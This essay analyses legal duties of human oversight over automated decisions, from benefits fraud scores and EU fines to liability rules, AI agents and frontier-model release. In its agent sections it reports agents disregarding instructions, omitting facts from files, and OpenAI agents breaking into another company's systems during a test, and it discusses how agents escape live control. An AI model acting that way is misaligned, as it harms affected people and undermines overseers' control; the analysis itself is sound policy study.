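Most of these experiments measure accuracy, but laws often have other aims, such as preventing discrimination. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones (about 91 per cent against 84 or 85 per cent) because they used gender and nationality, so a legislature that wanted only accuracy would have to prefer the models that discriminate. All the figures may be too high, since the researchers did not test the models on separate data.

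Some decisions also have no answer that a researcher could mark as correct, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out about fairness in hiring. A similar question is how much six years of caring for a parent should count towards a job as a store manager. Green therefore asks of any decision how far the algorithm can be trusted and how much discretion is needed. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, he would leave it primarily or solely to people, even if the algorithm is good.

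The remaining argument for human determination is that it makes decisions legitimate and keeps someone responsible for them, even when it does not make them more accurate. Surveys and experiments that Green cites support part of this argument, since people tend to see decisions by algorithms as less fair and trustworthy than decisions by people.

But an official's signature can produce that trust even if the official approves every flag unread. A claimant who feels better because a person decided has then been misled. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague assurances about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. Legitimacy can count in favour of human review only if the official considered the claimant's reasons and could have accepted them. Huq and Ulgen disagree about whether people have a right to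 such a review.

Human review can make decisions less accurate even when officials really consider each case. If officials reviewing benefit claims lowered accuracy by four percentage points, as people did with the hotel reviews, 10,000 claims would produce 400 more wrong decisions. Some would go against honest claimants, and the greater respect shown by the procedure would be a strange justification to give a family that lost its flat as a result.

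A legislature can avoid most of this conflict by requiring a human decision only for refusals, as California does for medical necessity, and by continuing payments until the official decides. The official can then turn a refusal into a payment but cannot turn a payment into a refusal. No claimant is worse off for having a human decision-maker, and the public pays for the official's mistakes. This answers the accuracy objection fairly well for benefits, medical treatment and suspended accounts, but it does not suit every field. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant puts other people at risk, so society may not be willing to accept errors that all favor the defendant.

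The argument from responsibility is weaker. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. According to Green, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, but he also blamed the officers, telling a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

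The officers deserved blame, since they should have checked the match. But requiring a person to decide also gave everyone above them somebody to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of such "scapegoating", because oversight often fails for reasons outside the overseer's control. It is fair to hold an official responsible for what she could have found out and changed. The people who chose the system, set her caseload and decided what she could see should answer for the rest. Under that standard, those people in Detroit would have had to explain why the police were using a system that their own chief believed to be wrong 96% of the time.

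## Who answers when the duty is broken?

When an organisation breaks a duty to involve a person in its decisions, a regulator can fine it or order it to change, the person affected can demand an explanation or a new decision, and a court can award compensation. These remedies do not all help the same people. A fine may lead a benefits office to treat future claimants better, but it does not help a woman who has already lost her flat, because the money goes to the state.

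### Fines and orders

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, for practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. A developer that ignores the design rules on oversight, or a deployer that fails to assign competent overseers, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small one. Authorities can also order a company to correct a system or withdraw it from the market.

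The AI Act's fines of up to €15 million do not cover the rights impact assessment or the duty to explain a decision, so any penalty for neglecting those depends on what each member state enacts. Each state also decides whether to fine its own public bodies. Germany chose not to under the GDPR. If it does the same under the Act, a benefits office there could neglect its oversight duties without risking a fine, though an authority could still order it to comply.

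The Act's duties for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027, so the decided cases come from data protection law. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, has twice fined Foodinho, a food delivery firm partly owned by Glovo. Foodinho used an algorithm to allocate shifts among its riders. According to *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, 35 per cent of each rider's "excellence score" depended on working at busy times and only 15 per cent on customers' ratings. A rider who stayed at home on Friday evenings to look after her children could therefore lose more of her score than one who received poor ratings from every customer.

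In June 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million (*Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*). Eurofound's database entry *Foodinho fined 2.6 million by the Italian data protection authority* (2023) lists the lack of any procedure for obtaining human intervention among the violations. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that Foodinho had about 19,000 riders in Italy, and that riders had no way to challenge the system's decision to exclude them from taking orders. It also reported that the company had 150 days to make changes.

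The Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million in its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024). When Foodinho blocked couriers' accounts, it sent them standard messages that did not mention their right to contest the decision, and Eurofound records that it still had no provision for human intervention. This time the Garante ordered the company to have adequately trained staff check the algorithm's decisions, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024). The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Foodinho did not contest the measures, paid a reduced fine and obtained 90 more days to comply.

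A second fine for a similar omission suggests that the first was too small or that nobody followed it up properly. The order to use trained staff probably helps riders more than either fine, provided the staff also have the time and authority to reverse a decision.

German authorities have fined lenders for failing to explain automated decisions, not for making them without human review. In Hamburg, an algorithm rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, with no human involved. When they asked why, the company did not answer adequately. The authority's announcement, HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), gives the fine as €492,000, substantially reduced because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures. The company accepted the fine. Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 for a similar refusal to explain, according to the IAPP, an association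 of privacy professionals.

The €825 million fine on Uber in 2026 is on a different scale. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts it at about 46 per cent of the legal maximum of 4 per cent of annual turnover. The fine equals roughly a week of Uber's revenue. Uber calls it disproportionate. The company says in Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivation. The regulator disputes the last point. The figure of 126 covers only one year and one of the two grounds, so it understates the harm, but the judges hearing the appeal may well want to know how many people the practice affected.

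CNIL, the French regulator, says it received the drivers' complaint in 2020. The drivers therefore waited about six years for a decision, and none of the fine goes to them.

In each of these cases, software decided alone or the company failed to explain the result, so a cautious company could conclude that it should hire someone to click "approve". Europe's data protection authorities may soon correct that impression. They have chosen automated recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027, and *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post by the compliance company Privacy Track, predicts that they will test whether human review is real.

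### An explanation and a new decision

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. She failed even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the check. A federal court later agreed that the agency had not explained enough, but the city office responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the agency had already complied. CK had to sue again, and a Vienna court referred her case to the CJEU.

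In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a woman assessed by a credit agency was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Sending her a mathematical formula would not be enough, since she could not be expected to understand it. The agency might satisfy the rule by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or the court, which then weighs the two interests. National law may not replace that weighing with a general rule against disclosure.

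An explanation of this kind would help the claimant in the benefits office. If the office tells her that her stated income is €400 a month below her employer's figure, and that her fraud score would have been 35 instead of 92 if the two had matched, she knows which document to fetch. A list of the types of data in the score would not help her. SCHUFA gave a consumer that kind of standard disclosure, and the data protection commissioner in Hesse accepted it in 2020. According to PPC Land, a court in Wiesbaden rejected it after the CJEU's ruling.

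The GDPR right to an explanation may not apply once an official has signed off on a decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, however, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, even if a person made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) therefore advises companies that use AI in decisions to consider the Act alongside the GDPR.

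EU or national law can create exceptions to the right to an explanation under Article 86, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The deployer must give the explanation but may not know how the software works, and the developer owes the claimant nothing under this article. The claimant probably cannot rely on the right before December 2027.

Neither the CJEU's ruling nor Article 86 entitles anyone to a new decision. The applicant who ranked 140th for the store manager's job might learn that the program had marked her down for six years out of work, and the supermarket chain could still refuse to look at her CV again. She could insist on human intervention under the GDPR only if the decision was solely automated. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, she could complain to the authority that supervises the market, but it does not have to rule on her case. She would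 have to sue, perhaps for discrimination, with the explanation as evidence.

The housing claimant is better off because administrative law generally lets people appeal against a public body's decision. The person who hears the appeal must be able to change the result. The Garante's order comes close to this, since it required Foodinho to have trained staff check decisions. Speed matters as much as the power to change the result, because a family can lose its home in weeks. A court may help the claimant most by ordering the office to keep paying until the appeal is decided. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people in Britain often cannot effectively challenge decisions involving AI, partly because they do not know that it played a role. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) treats this as a threat to the right to a remedy.

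### When the operator takes the blame

An appeal can restore the claimant's benefit, but she may also want compensation for the flat. Article 82 of the GDPR already lets anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation, including distress, claim compensation from the organisation responsible. The organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A man in Bremen whose SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance won €1,000, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the Uber drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. But if the office did not break data protection law, perhaps because an official did make the decision but made it carelessly, the claimant has to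 prove fault under ordinary national law.

A court looking for fault tends to start with whoever was nearest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the accidents Elish studied, a human operator with limited control took the blame, which protected the technology's reputation. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, a valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that it had closed, and much of the public blame fell on them. Elish's case studies document how this happens, but they cannot establish how often it does.

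In a harder case, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charges. The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, attributes her distraction to the job itself, because people who passively monitor a mostly reliable system stop paying attention. This explains her lapse but does not fully excuse it, since she could have kept her phone in her bag. But she had no control over Uber's recent decision to reduce its test crews from two people to one, or over the software, which detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact but did not recognise her as a pedestrian.

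The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes a test that would stop courts from blaming a human reviewer merely for being present. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), her paper compares Spanish and French law and argues that a court should ask whether the reviewer had real control and exercised it. Control requires access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. Logs and other records help to prove these conditions but are not themselves a condition.

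Under this test, an official who had ninety seconds per file and no access to payroll records is not at fault for missing a clerical error. She is at fault if she had twenty minutes and could have opened the records on her screen but didn't.

Even then, the claimant must show that a proper review would have made a difference. She often cannot prove this with certainty, so Silva Urdaneta would allow compensation for a lost chance where national law recognises it. If a careful official would have caught the error in six cases out of ten, a court might award the claimant 60 per cent of her loss.

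When the official lacked control, Silva Urdaneta does not automatically transfer the liability to the office or the software company. The court must find out who controlled the condition that mattered. It was the office if the caseload was the problem, and it may have been the company if the screen hid the employer's figure.

This is fair to everyone who might have to pay, but it puts a heavy burden on the claimant. Employers normally answer for the faults of their staff, so an official's carelessness gives the claimant an easy claim against the office. Once the official is cleared, that claim may disappear. She then has to prove that the office organised its work badly or that the company designed its product badly, and she does not have the documents she needs to do so.

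Htin would ease this burden by specifying in advance what care requires. He starts from a formula that the American judge Learned Hand used for negligence. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose telephoning a claimant before stopping her payment costs the office €10 in staff time. If one flag in ten is wrong and a wrongful stop costs a family €3,000 on average, the expected loss is €300 per flag. Even if a call catches only half the mistakes, it prevents €150 of expected loss for €10, so an office that does not call is negligent.

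The formula works less well where nobody can perform the check. A hospital may buy an AI system because it detects tumours from image patterns that no doctor can see. Htin argues that *B* is then practically infinite, so the hospital is not negligent when its doctor fails to correct the system. He would therefore make developers prove that their tools allow meaningful oversight. If a system causes harm that nobody can explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Deployers would have to train staff for the system's failures and design the reviewer's job around what people can do.

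The presumption would help claimants, but the exception is too broad. The best-known standards of this kind, such as the EU's harmonised standard on quality management, cover a company's procedures but not the design of its screens.

### The developer's liability for its product

From 9 December 2026, a claimant in the EU may not need to prove that the developer was negligent. Member states have until that day to adopt the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and their rules will apply to products that reach the market after that date. Manufacturers of defective products have been liable without fault since the 1980s, but it was disputed whether software counted as a product. Under the directive, software is a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Free open-source software outside commercial activity is exempt. Developers remain liable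 for defects caused by later updates under their control.

The directive also makes a case easier to prove. If the injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Htin describes a further presumption for AI systems so complex that the victim cannot explain how they caused harm, but he makes it sound more automatic than it is. The victim must still show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

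The developer's liability to the victim also does not shrink because someone else's act or omission, such as a human overseer's, contributed to the damage. If a defective medical AI system misses a tumour and a tired radiologist approves the result, the patient can claim her full loss from the developer. The developer may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital, but a contract between the two cannot reduce what the patient gets.

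None of this helps the housing claimant, because the directive compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for a refused benefit, a missed job or discrimination. The table compares the claims open to her.

| Claim | Who pays | What she must prove | Lost benefit or rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 82 | The organisation responsible for the data processing | A breach that caused damage | Covered |
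| Fault under national law | Whoever was careless, or their employer | Carelessness and its effect | Often covered, but some countries restrict claims for purely financial loss |
| Product Liability Directive | The developer | A defect and its effect, with help from presumptions | Not covered |

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made the second of these claims easier. It would have let courts order developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, such as one in the AI Act, and the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. The proposal covered any loss that national law recognises, including the effects of discrimination.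 In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The loss is real for people whom software rejects without human involvement, but it is smaller than it first appears for the housing claimant. In the recitals, the Commission reasoned that the proposal did not need to cover cases where a person assessed an AI system's advice and then acted, because the damage could be traced to a human act and proof would be no harder than usual. That reasoning ignores automation bias. An official who follows the red flag every time is still formally assessing advice, so the claimant would have had to prove her case without any presumption.

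### Contracts between developers and deployers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to "pass on liability" to deployers, who often have less power and money and are badly placed to find risks or prevent harm. UK law makes this easier because it applies mainly to the use of AI systems rather than their design.

Developers usually pass liability on by contract. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms. It describes contract as generally "the primary basis" for dividing liability within an AI supply chain, according to passages quoted by the law firm Freshfields. A software company's standard terms might require the benefits office to check every flag, give no promise of accuracy, and limit any claim to one year's fees. These terms do not bind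 the claimant, who never agreed to them. But if she wins £20,000 from the office, it may be unable to recover the money from the company, which then has little financial reason to fix the program.

The taskforce is more satisfied with the law than the committee is. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that contract, negligence, product liability and other established rules can largely handle AI harms without a special regime. The taskforce also expects careless users and developers of narrow tools to face liability more readily than companies that build general-purpose models. It asked whether a judge could find a rule to apply, while the committee asked whether the rules place responsibility on those best able to prevent harm. An English judge could therefore decide the claimant's case against the office easily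 and still leave the loss with a party that was not best able to prevent it.

There is still a good case for making the deployer pay. The benefits office chose to buy the program, set the threshold for stopping payments, and decided how many files each official reads. It also gains from the staff time saved. The claimant knows the office but may never learn who built the software. A developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and Htin warns that making it pay for each misuse could stifle open-source projects. An office that knows it will pay also has a reason to ask hard questions before buying.

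Those who would rather make the developer pay can reply that the office may get no useful answers. A small town cannot inspect the program's training data or negotiate with a company that offers one standard contract. The developer can also fix many faults more cheaply. Suppose 200 towns use the same program, and it wrongly flags people who are paid weekly. The developer could correct this once for €50,000. If each town had to detect the fault and work around it for €5,000, they would spend €1 million in total. Htin draws on the same idea, developed by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that the party able to prevent harm at the least cost should bear its cost.

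The two arguments concern different stages of a claim. The claimant needs one defendant she can find, so it makes sense for the deployer to pay her in full. The deployer should then be able to recover from the developer whatever part of the loss came from things the developer controlled, and a standard contract should not be able to remove that right. The main objection is that developers would raise their prices. They probably would, but the town would then see the cost of a risky program before buying it instead of after a lawsuit.

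The Joint Committee's proposal is broader but less detailed. Everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system would have to exercise due diligence according to their role and the seriousness of the risk, and the most dangerous systems would need prior approval. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, notes that the committee drafted no clauses. The proposal therefore leaves open whether a developer that neglected its own due diligence could still make the deployer bear the cost by contract.

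### No legal personality for machines

Holding the machine itself responsible is another way to shift the blame, and some legislatures have ruled it out. Idaho declared in 2022 that AI shall not have legal personhood, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. In 2017, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to explore giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Many researchers and lawyers objected, and by 2020 Parliament saw no need for such a status.

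The practical objection is that a machine owns nothing unless somebody gives it assets, so a developer could put a small fund in an AI system's name and leave claimants to share it. Companies can already do something similar with a subsidiary that has little money, but a subsidiary has directors whom a court can question.

Air Canada tried the argument even though its chatbot had no such status. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his flight. When he claimed the difference, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

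The tribunal reached that result without a special statute, so laws like Idaho's and Utah's mostly guard against courts deciding differently in the future. Denying that a fraud-detection program is a legal person removes one possible defendant, but the official, the office and the software company can still blame each other.

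## Can the duty reach AI agents and the most capable models?

Most of the duties described so far suit software that produces a result, such as a score, for a person to accept or reject. An AI agent instead pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as searching records and sending messages, and chooses each step based on the last. Often it produces no single result for a person to approve.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its fraud score with an agent that investigates claims. The agent looks up tax and address records, emails employers, writes to claimants, sets deadlines for their replies and updates the files. If it handles 1,000 claims a day and takes 20 steps on each, officials who spent 15 seconds approving each step would need about 83 hours to approve one day's work. The office would have to employ more than ten people just to approve the steps, and would then have little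 reason to use an agent.

More officials would not solve the problem, because a series of reasonable steps can add up to a harmful result. Suppose an AI agent finds that a claimant's stated income does not match her employer's records. It emails the employer, but the payroll clerk is on holiday and does not answer. The agent then writes to the claimant, gives her seven days to explain, and closes the claim when she does not reply. An official would probably approve each step, and none is called a refusal.

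*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. An agent manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but she could not see it in any single refusal. A weekly review would reveal it only after the students had lost their meetings.

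Agents can also do well in one place and badly in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Today's models are more capable, and two trials are little evidence about agents in general. Still, a benefits office should not assume that an agent supervised by another agent will behave there as it did in the developer's test.

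### Does Article 14 fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the AI Act assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. People can override or stop a system only if they can follow its actions as they happen, and if those actions can technically be stopped or reversed. Neither is certain when agents work faster than people can read, or when one agent hands tasks to several others.

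An automatic stop works only if somebody has predicted which events should trigger it, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may cause harm that nobody predicted. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. The benefits office can restore a payment, but it cannot unsend an email telling an employer that one of his staff is under investigation for fraud.

The argument about stopping is weaker when a person presses the button, because she can act without a list of dangers if she has enough time to notice that something is wrong. But a developer could argue that monitoring 20,000 steps a day live is neither appropriate nor proportionate, and Article 14 does not specify what should replace it.

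Many agents also fall outside Article 14, because the Act classifies systems by their use. An agent that decides who is eligible for housing benefit is high-risk, while one that buys the office's furniture normally is not, even if both run on the same model.

The company that sells the benefits agent may also know too little about the agent, which it has probably built on another company's general-purpose model. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not make the model's developer disclose enough for the seller to design good oversight. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models lists loss of control as a risk but has little guidance on how to supervise agents or stop them.

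Their criticism of the rules for deployers is less convincing. They say that the developer must specify oversight measures but the deployer does not have to carry them out. However, deployers must follow the instructions, which describe those measures, and Article 26(3) mentions deployers' freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing" the measures. That wording implies that deployers will implement them, although no court has yet confirmed this reading.

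### Deciding in advance

Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can usefully approve every step an agent takes, so they propose moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. The person the agent works for, whom they call the principal, first writes down the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules give no answer, and when it must hand the matter to a person.

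Other software helps enforce these instructions, for example by blocking the agent's access to certain databases or alerting an official when the agent is unsure. Afterwards, the principal reviews what the agent did and the reasons it recorded, looks for patterns, and revises the instructions. People still intervene while the agent is working, but mainly in situations the principal specified beforehand.

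Baum and colleagues argue that directing an agent through written instructions can satisfy Article 14 if the developer builds an agent that can follow them, lets people inspect its work, and allows them to change its behaviour. Writing the instructions could then be part of the deployer's job under Article 26. However, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties, and it is unclear whether detailed instructions could count as such a modification. It would be perverse if they did, because an office would then take on extra duties by setting careful limits.

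The table compares how the benefits agent would work under live supervision and under limits set in advance.

| Stage | Live supervision | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The office trains officials to watch the agent | The director decides what the agent may do and which cases it must hand over |
| Searching records | The agent acts unless an official interrupts | The agent searches only the databases that the director has opened to it |
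| Writing to an employer | An official must spot a harmful message before it goes out | The agent may ask about pay but may not mention fraud |
| No reply from the claimant | An official must notice that the claim is about to close | The agent must pass the file to an official |
| Stopping a payment | An official can override the agent if she sees the decision in time | An official decides, because the agent cannot operate the payment system |
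| Afterwards | Officials correct the mistakes they find | Staff check samples and patterns, and the director revises the limits |

Under live supervision, a person affects the claimant's case only by interrupting the agent. Two officials, each working eight hours and spending 15 seconds per step, could look at about a fifth of the agent's steps. They would catch the problem with the claimant's deadline only if it came up in that fifth and the official looking at it recognised it.

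Under the second arrangement, the director decides at the start and again when she revises the limits, and an official decides whether to stop the payment. But the official has this role only because the director chose to require it. The director could instead have let the agent stop any payment below €200 a month, and nobody would have decided those claims, just as nobody decided the automatic stops above a set fraud score. Only a law that reserves the decision for a person can prevent this.

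Denying the agent access to the payment system is also safer than telling it not to stop payments, because an agent may misunderstand or disregard an instruction. But the official still sees what the agent has put in the file. If the agent writes "employer did not confirm income" and omits the clerk's out-of-office message, the official may stop the payment in good faith, so she needs the original emails and enough time to read them.

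### What an inspection can show

What an inspector can establish afterwards depends on what the agent's records contain. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers a log that records only what an agent did, when, and whether the software permitted it. An inspector could not tell from such a log whether a person had been able to intervene. The log would also have to show who had the authority to stop the action and how much time that person had.

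The same problem arises with the agent's own authority. Suppose that at noon the director withdraws the agent's permission to contact employers, and at 12.03 the agent emails one. If the log only marks the email as "permitted", nobody can tell from it whether the software had received the director's change. Making the log tamper-proof would not help, because the missing information was never in it. Janssen plans to test whether experts reach more correct findings with richer records, but has not yet reported results. The point about missing information does not depend on those results.

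Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written limits and inspection reports can create an illusion of control. Their account also covers only a single human principal. It leaves out groups of agents that negotiate with each other and principals that are institutions, such as the benefits office. The office's director may be following the ministry's rules, using a software company's default settings, and relying on agents that report to other agents. The theory would need to cover such cases before it could help claimants much.

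Under their theory, the principal must answer for harm within her role even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This is a moral duty to explain, and it does not settle who pays compensation. They also go further than most critics of agents in thinking current agents probably do not meet their conditions. Where advance oversight is necessary and a high-risk agent cannot support it, they say the office should postpone using the agent.

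### Who decides to train or release a model?

The director can refuse to use an agent, but she has no say over whether anyone trains the model that powers it. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, the decision to cede control stays with human beings. For the most capable models, a few executives of the company that builds them usually make that decision. This satisfies the text literally, but the people who will live with the consequences take no part.

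Some of these decisions are clearly hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back published weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), because anyone can keep a copy. Training matters too, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

The main rules mostly regulate how developers assess and report risks.

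| Rule | What it requires | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Testing, reduction of risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | The developer, but the European Commission can later restrict or recall the model |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that the developer must follow, a report at release, incident reports | The developer |
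| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures, with incident reports within 72 hours | The developer |
| US government access before release | Nothing formally, since the framework is voluntary | Formally the developer, but the government has used other powers to intervene |

The EU's duties go beyond disclosure. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise not to proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable, but they set the criteria themselves.

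Commitment 8 of the code also requires companies to say who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the controls work. The people who hold these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Commitment 8 comes closer than any of the American rules to requiring a human decision-maker with the means to decide. But the decision-maker works for the company, and nobody outside the company has to agree to the release.

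Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model. A withdrawal order is a public decision, but it normally comes after release and cannot recover weights that people have already downloaded.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The framework must cover how the developer reviews those risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and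 its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop a promise to pause as long as it explained why.

SB 53 mentions "meaningful human oversight" only in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model carrying out a large cyberattack without such oversight. It does not require anyone to provide that oversight.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further and would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced the ban with duties much like California's. Even under the ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, and a court would have reviewed that judgment only if the state sued.

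A June 2026 executive order created the voluntary framework that lets the US government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. In October, the legal publication *Lawfare* described the result as de facto licensing. If so, the government is deciding which models can be released, but through a poor process, because outsiders cannot tell which risks count or how a company could challenge a refusal. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release the information about the framework that would make this clear.

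### When no specific duty exists

A state can sometimes rely on general law instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computer systems during a security evaluation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

SB 53 does not specify how a company must isolate agents during a test. But if the court applies ordinary negligence principles, it will need to know who approved the test, what limits they set, who was watching, and whether that person could have stopped the agents in time. Advance oversight is supposed to settle these same matters. A court could therefore make advance oversight a legal standard of care, even though no statute uses the term.

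California has not proved its allegations, and OpenAI could settle without a judge ruling on what care required. A lawsuit also starts only after the harm has occurred. That may be acceptable if the defendant can pay for the damage, but a developer could not compensate everyone for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

### Proposals for a public decision

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The letter matters for human determination because its signatories work for the companies that now decide how fast this development goes, yet they wanted governments to help make slowing down possible.

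In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to outline legislation that would require developers of the most capable models to assess risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside the company. The government would be able to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

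Only the power to block training would take the final decision away from the company. Risk assessments and tests produce information that somebody still has to act on. After the waiting period, work resumes unless somebody intervenes, as with the two days for objecting to a benefits letter.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The concern is reasonable when a leading company proposes rules for its own industry. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a competitor with $30 million could not survive. Large companies might also supply most of the experts who write the tests.

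A legislature could reduce the first danger by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 does for its main duties, and the second by having a public body choose and pay the evaluators. A waiting period would probably burden the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models. The objection therefore supports examining the drafting more than it supports leaving the decision with those companies. Officials can also abuse a power to block models, for example to punish a company that has criticised the government, so the legislature would need to publish the criteria for blocking one and allow a quick appeal to a court.

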